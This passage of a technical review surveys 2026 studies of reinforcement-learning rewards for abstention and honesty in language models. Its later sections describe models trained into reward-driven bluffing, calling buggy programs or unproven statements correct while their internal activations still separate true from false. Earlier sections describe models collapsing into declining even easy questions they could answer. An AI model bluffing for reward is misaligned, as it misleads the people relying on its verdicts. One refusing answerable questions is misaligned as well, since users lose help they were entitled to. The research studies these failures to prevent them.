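With a reward of −0.5, the threshold equals the success rate of a blind guess among four options, so declining is never better than guessing, and neither model declined any questions. At the other end of the reward range, Granite declined every question, although it had answered 47% correctly before training. A model able to distinguish its reliable answers from its unreliable ones would still have answered some questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

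### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). The table shows results for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct when it received retrieved documents with each question. The second row shows the results of training with a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for everything else.

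| Training | CRAG: right | CRAG: wrong | CRAG: declined | All four: right | All four: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

On CRAG, TruthRL answered 3.7 percentage points fewer questions correctly than the two-valued reward did, and 20.1 points fewer incorrectly. It also declined to answer 84.5% of a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly. Without documents, it still greatly reduced wrong answers, but average accuracy fell below the untrained model's, from 32.1% to 31.0% for Llama and from 22.7% to 18.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

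Wei and colleagues' main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is also the average of TruthRL's training reward. They tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for declining on CRAG and recommend 0, which had the highest score (37.2, against 30.8 and 34.7). That recommendation depends on how the score counts declined questions. If each one counted as half a right answer, the model trained with 0.5 would score 51.6 and the model trained with 0 would score 49.2.

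The same runs allow a rough check of the threshold. Raising the reward for declining from 0 to 0.5 increased declining by 9.7 points and reduced right answers by 6.1 points. If both models would have answered the same questions correctly had neither declined any, about 63% of the newly declined questions would have had right answers, which fits a threshold that moves from 0.5 to 0.75. For the increase from −0.5 to 0, the share is only 13%, below the 25% to 50% that the rule predicts.

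### How GRPO loses the price

GRPO's normalisation can cancel the developer's choice of how much more to reward declining than answering wrongly. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and four rollouts that decline, each with a reward of −1 + δ. The mean is −1 + δ/2 and the standard deviation is δ/2, so the advantages are −1 and +1 for every positive δ. Setting δ to 0.01 therefore has the same effect as setting it to 1. Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be −δ/2 and +δ/2, and a small δ would push the model only slightly towards declining.

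The reward for declining matters again once the group contains a right answer. With one right answer, three wrong ones and four rollouts that decline, declining gets an advantage of 0.38 if its reward is 0, and an advantage of 0 if its reward is −0.5. But on a question that the model gets right 10% of the time, all four attempts are wrong 66% of the time.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers can also stop mattering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, consider a model that rarely answers. If seven of eight rollouts decline, the single answer gets an advantage of +2.65 when it is right and −2.65 when it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. The effective threshold for answering is therefore one half. If the developer set λ = 4.5 to get a threshold of 0.82, GRPO still pushes the model towards answering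 a question on which it has a 60% chance of being right. When the model answers more often, the penalty affects the advantages again and GRPO pushes the model towards declining. The model settles at roughly one answer per group, so how often it answers such questions depends on the number of rollouts in a group.

GDPO would lose the price in every group if declining had a reward of its own, unless the developer applied the price after normalising.

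### Early collapse and a two-stage repair

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that TruthRL's reward could make a model decline too often, too early. They trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions and sorted the rollout groups by the kinds of responses they contained. Among groups that mixed declining with answers, the most common kind had only wrong answers, and in those groups declining always has a positive advantage. With a batch size of 64, the model soon declined every question. All rewards in a group were then equal, so learning stopped. Larger batches avoided total collapse, but accuracy still dropped early in training.

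KARL sets the reward according to whether any rollout in a group answers correctly. If one does, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and declining both earn −1. If none does, declining earns 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use this reward. The other half give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups in that half without a right answer have no effect on training. In the second stage, all questions use the group-dependent reward.

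| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 44.5% |
| Correctness only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 63.0% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 24.2% |

Models trained with KARL gave more right answers than those trained with TruthRL's reward, but also more wrong ones. By Wei and colleagues' score, KARL is ahead for Llama (26.0 to 23.4) and behind for Qwen (2.1 to 6.8). Part of the difference probably comes from KARL's lower threshold, the chance of success below which declining earns more than attempting. If seven other rollouts attempt a question, then under KARL's raw rewards an eighth does better to decline only if (1−p)⁷ is greater than p, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. This requires p to be below about 0.2. Gao and colleagues did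 not compare KARL with a fixed reward that had a similarly low threshold.

The two stages seem to matter. When the group-dependent reward applied to all questions from the start, Llama's accuracy was 36.0%, compared with 42.7% with both stages.

### Adjusting the advantage for difficulty

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, wanted the incentive to decline to depend on how hard each question is. They estimated the success rate p̂ for a question as the share of right answers among the rollouts that attempted it. A reward of 1 − 2p̂ for declining would be higher on hard questions, but it would also raise the group's mean reward and so reduce the advantage of a rare right answer. In a test, this reward lowered accuracy from 67.07% to 66.31%.

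TIAR therefore computes the usual advantages with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and adds 1 − 2p̂ only to the rollouts that decline. This term is positive when the success rate p̂ is below one half and negative when it is above, so it strengthens the existing incentives on both sides of the threshold without moving it. In the group with four wrong answers, the kind that Gao and colleagues blame for the early collapse, it doubles the advantage of declining from 1 to 2.

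Pan and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well models chose when to decline. The score combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. TIAR beat TruthRL's reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, and average accuracy was almost the same (72.6% and 72.7%). Each result comes from one training run of 20 steps on 656 questions, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer TIAR.

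### Why the KL penalty may not prevent collapse

One might expect the KL penalty to stop a model from declining everything, since the reference model answers most questions. Che and colleagues prove that it can fail to do so. Suppose the model first chooses whether to answer. Let z be the probability that it answers, v the log-odds of answering and v₀ the log-odds under the reference model. If answering has an expected reward of m, the derivative of the objective with respect to v is

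$$z(1-z)\,\big[m-\beta\,(v-v_0)\big].$$

The factor z(1−z) multiplies both the reward term and the pull towards the reference model. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets almost no push from either term to start again.

The total penalty is also small. If the reference model answers 88% of questions, declining all of them gives a divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.02 per question. Under TruthRL's reward, a model that is right 40% of the time would average −0.2 per question by answering everything, so it would do better by never answering.

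On an easy question, m is positive and the reward favours answering. Collapse still spreads to easy questions because the same parameters govern the choice on every question, and the hard questions push those parameters towards declining. Che and colleagues prove that the plain policy gradient does not lead to this collapse if each question has its own parameter, or if answering everything earns a positive average reward. During a collapse, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

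To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard questions for which answering every question was a losing strategy. They restricted the model's first token to answering or declining. On 500 easy test questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions kept the median at 1.000. These runs did not divide by the standard deviation, so that step in GRPO did not cause the collapse. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering also collapsed within ten updates, but the model began answering again after more than 6,000.

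Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided this outcome because answering may have earned more reward on average than declining in its training data. That is plausible when the model has retrieved documents, since Llama then answered nearly half the CRAG questions correctly before training and could reach 60%.

### Deciding whether to answer after training

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to remove declining from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence q, and the developer applies a threshold to q only when people use the model. The reward resembles RLCR's, but gives correctness a weight of α:

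$$\alpha c+1-(q-c)^2,$$

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model reports its true chance p, the expected reward rises with p at a rate of α − 1 + 2p. RLCR's equal weights are exactly at the limit, so Che and colleagues recommend an α above 1, which makes the rate positive everywhere. The difference is largest on hard questions. At a success chance of 0.05, the rate is 0.1 with α = 1 and 1.1 with α = 2.

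With α = 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence exceeded the threshold on about 80% of questions after training, up from 47%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A small added layer computed the confidence from the model's internal state, so these runs do not test confidence stated in words. The developer can change the threshold later without retraining, which a reward for declining does not allow.

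### When bluffing is the safe choice

In the experiments so far, declining has a certain reward and answering is a gamble. Sometimes the dishonest option is the certain one. A test can prove that a program has a bug, but passing tests cannot prove that it has none. Suppose a reward pays b whenever the model calls a program correct, and pays r when the model calls it buggy and supplies an input on which it fails. On a buggy program, the bluff "correct" always earns b. The honest verdict earns r only if the model finds a failing input, which it does with probability p. Honesty therefore pays if

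$$\frac{pr}{b}>1.$$

A reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer has the same form. If λ is added to each value, declining earns a guaranteed λ, a right answer earns 1 + λ and a wrong answer earns 0. The condition for answering is still p > λ/(1+λ).

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked whether p, measured before training, predicts which behaviour wins. Their main task was a logic puzzle in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model earned b for claiming that the statement follows, even without a valid proof, but it earned r for saying that the statement does not follow only if it also gave a complete list of everything that does follow. They also used the program task and school mathematics with an option to decline.

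A run counted as surviving if the model gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant test cases, and as collapsed if it did so on at most 20%. For mathematics, the measure was the share of questions the model answered. The table gives the nearest values of pr/b at which every run collapsed or survived. "Pretrained" means the model first trained with a reward only for valid proofs and lists.

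| Task | p before training | Collapsed at | Survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two steps | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two steps, pretrained | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three steps | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three steps, pretrained | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Programs, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

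No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, so the simple prediction worked well as a safety margin. The prediction is less precise than the table may suggest, because many of the limits come from a single run and the gaps for programs are wide. The runs used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing by it would move the threshold for the two-step puzzles to r = b, a ratio of 0.77.

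The collapsed models could still tell the cases apart. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations. After the collapse, it still separated true from false statements on the two-step puzzles, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

### Runs that recovered

In some runs that started below the predicted threshold, honesty recovered because the model got better at the task. At a ratio of 0.95 on the two-step puzzles, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in all four runs, then rose to between 68% and 85%. Meanwhile, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07.

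To check that improvement caused the recovery, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a rule that gave a reward of r to a random 77% of honest verdicts, whether or not they were valid. The expected reward was the same at the start, but improving no longer increased it. All four of these runs collapsed. At a ratio of 0.80, the runs with a checker collapsed too, because the model stopped making honest attempts before it had improved enough.

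Honesty can also fall at first when the ratio is above 1. Half the programs in training were correct, and learning to label those "correct" also made the model label buggy ones "correct". At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model's detection of buggy programs fell from 66% to 0% and recovered to only 39% by the end of training. A larger reward for bug reports prevents this fall but can make the models less accurate on correct programs. At a ratio of 3, the two models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs "correct", down from 80% and 74%.

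### Which reward comes first

A model can earn a reward for bluffing or declining from the first training step, but it earns the reward for a skilled answer only when it succeeds. If it learns early to choose the certain reward, it attempts fewer skilled answers and has less chance to improve. The order of training can therefore change the result even when the final rewards are the same.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on the three-step puzzles. Three runs that used a ratio of 0.92 from the start ended between 20% and 47% honest. Three others, which started from the pretrained model and used the same rewards, ended between 78% and 82% honest. Pretraining had raised p from 0.66 to 0.77, so the same rewards gave a ratio of 1.07.

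Greater skill may not be the only reason. On the two-step puzzles, one model first trained with generous lottery rewards, which left p at 0.76. After the rewards were cut to a ratio of 0.93, its honesty fell to 29% but then recovered to 83%. The first phase had also taught the model to recognise statements that do follow, so training on those no longer pushed it towards bluffing.

Training the skill first can fail if it eliminates the other behaviour. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only correctness throughout KARL's first stage, the model stopped declining to answer altogether. The second stage then had no examples of this behaviour to reward, and the final model never declined.
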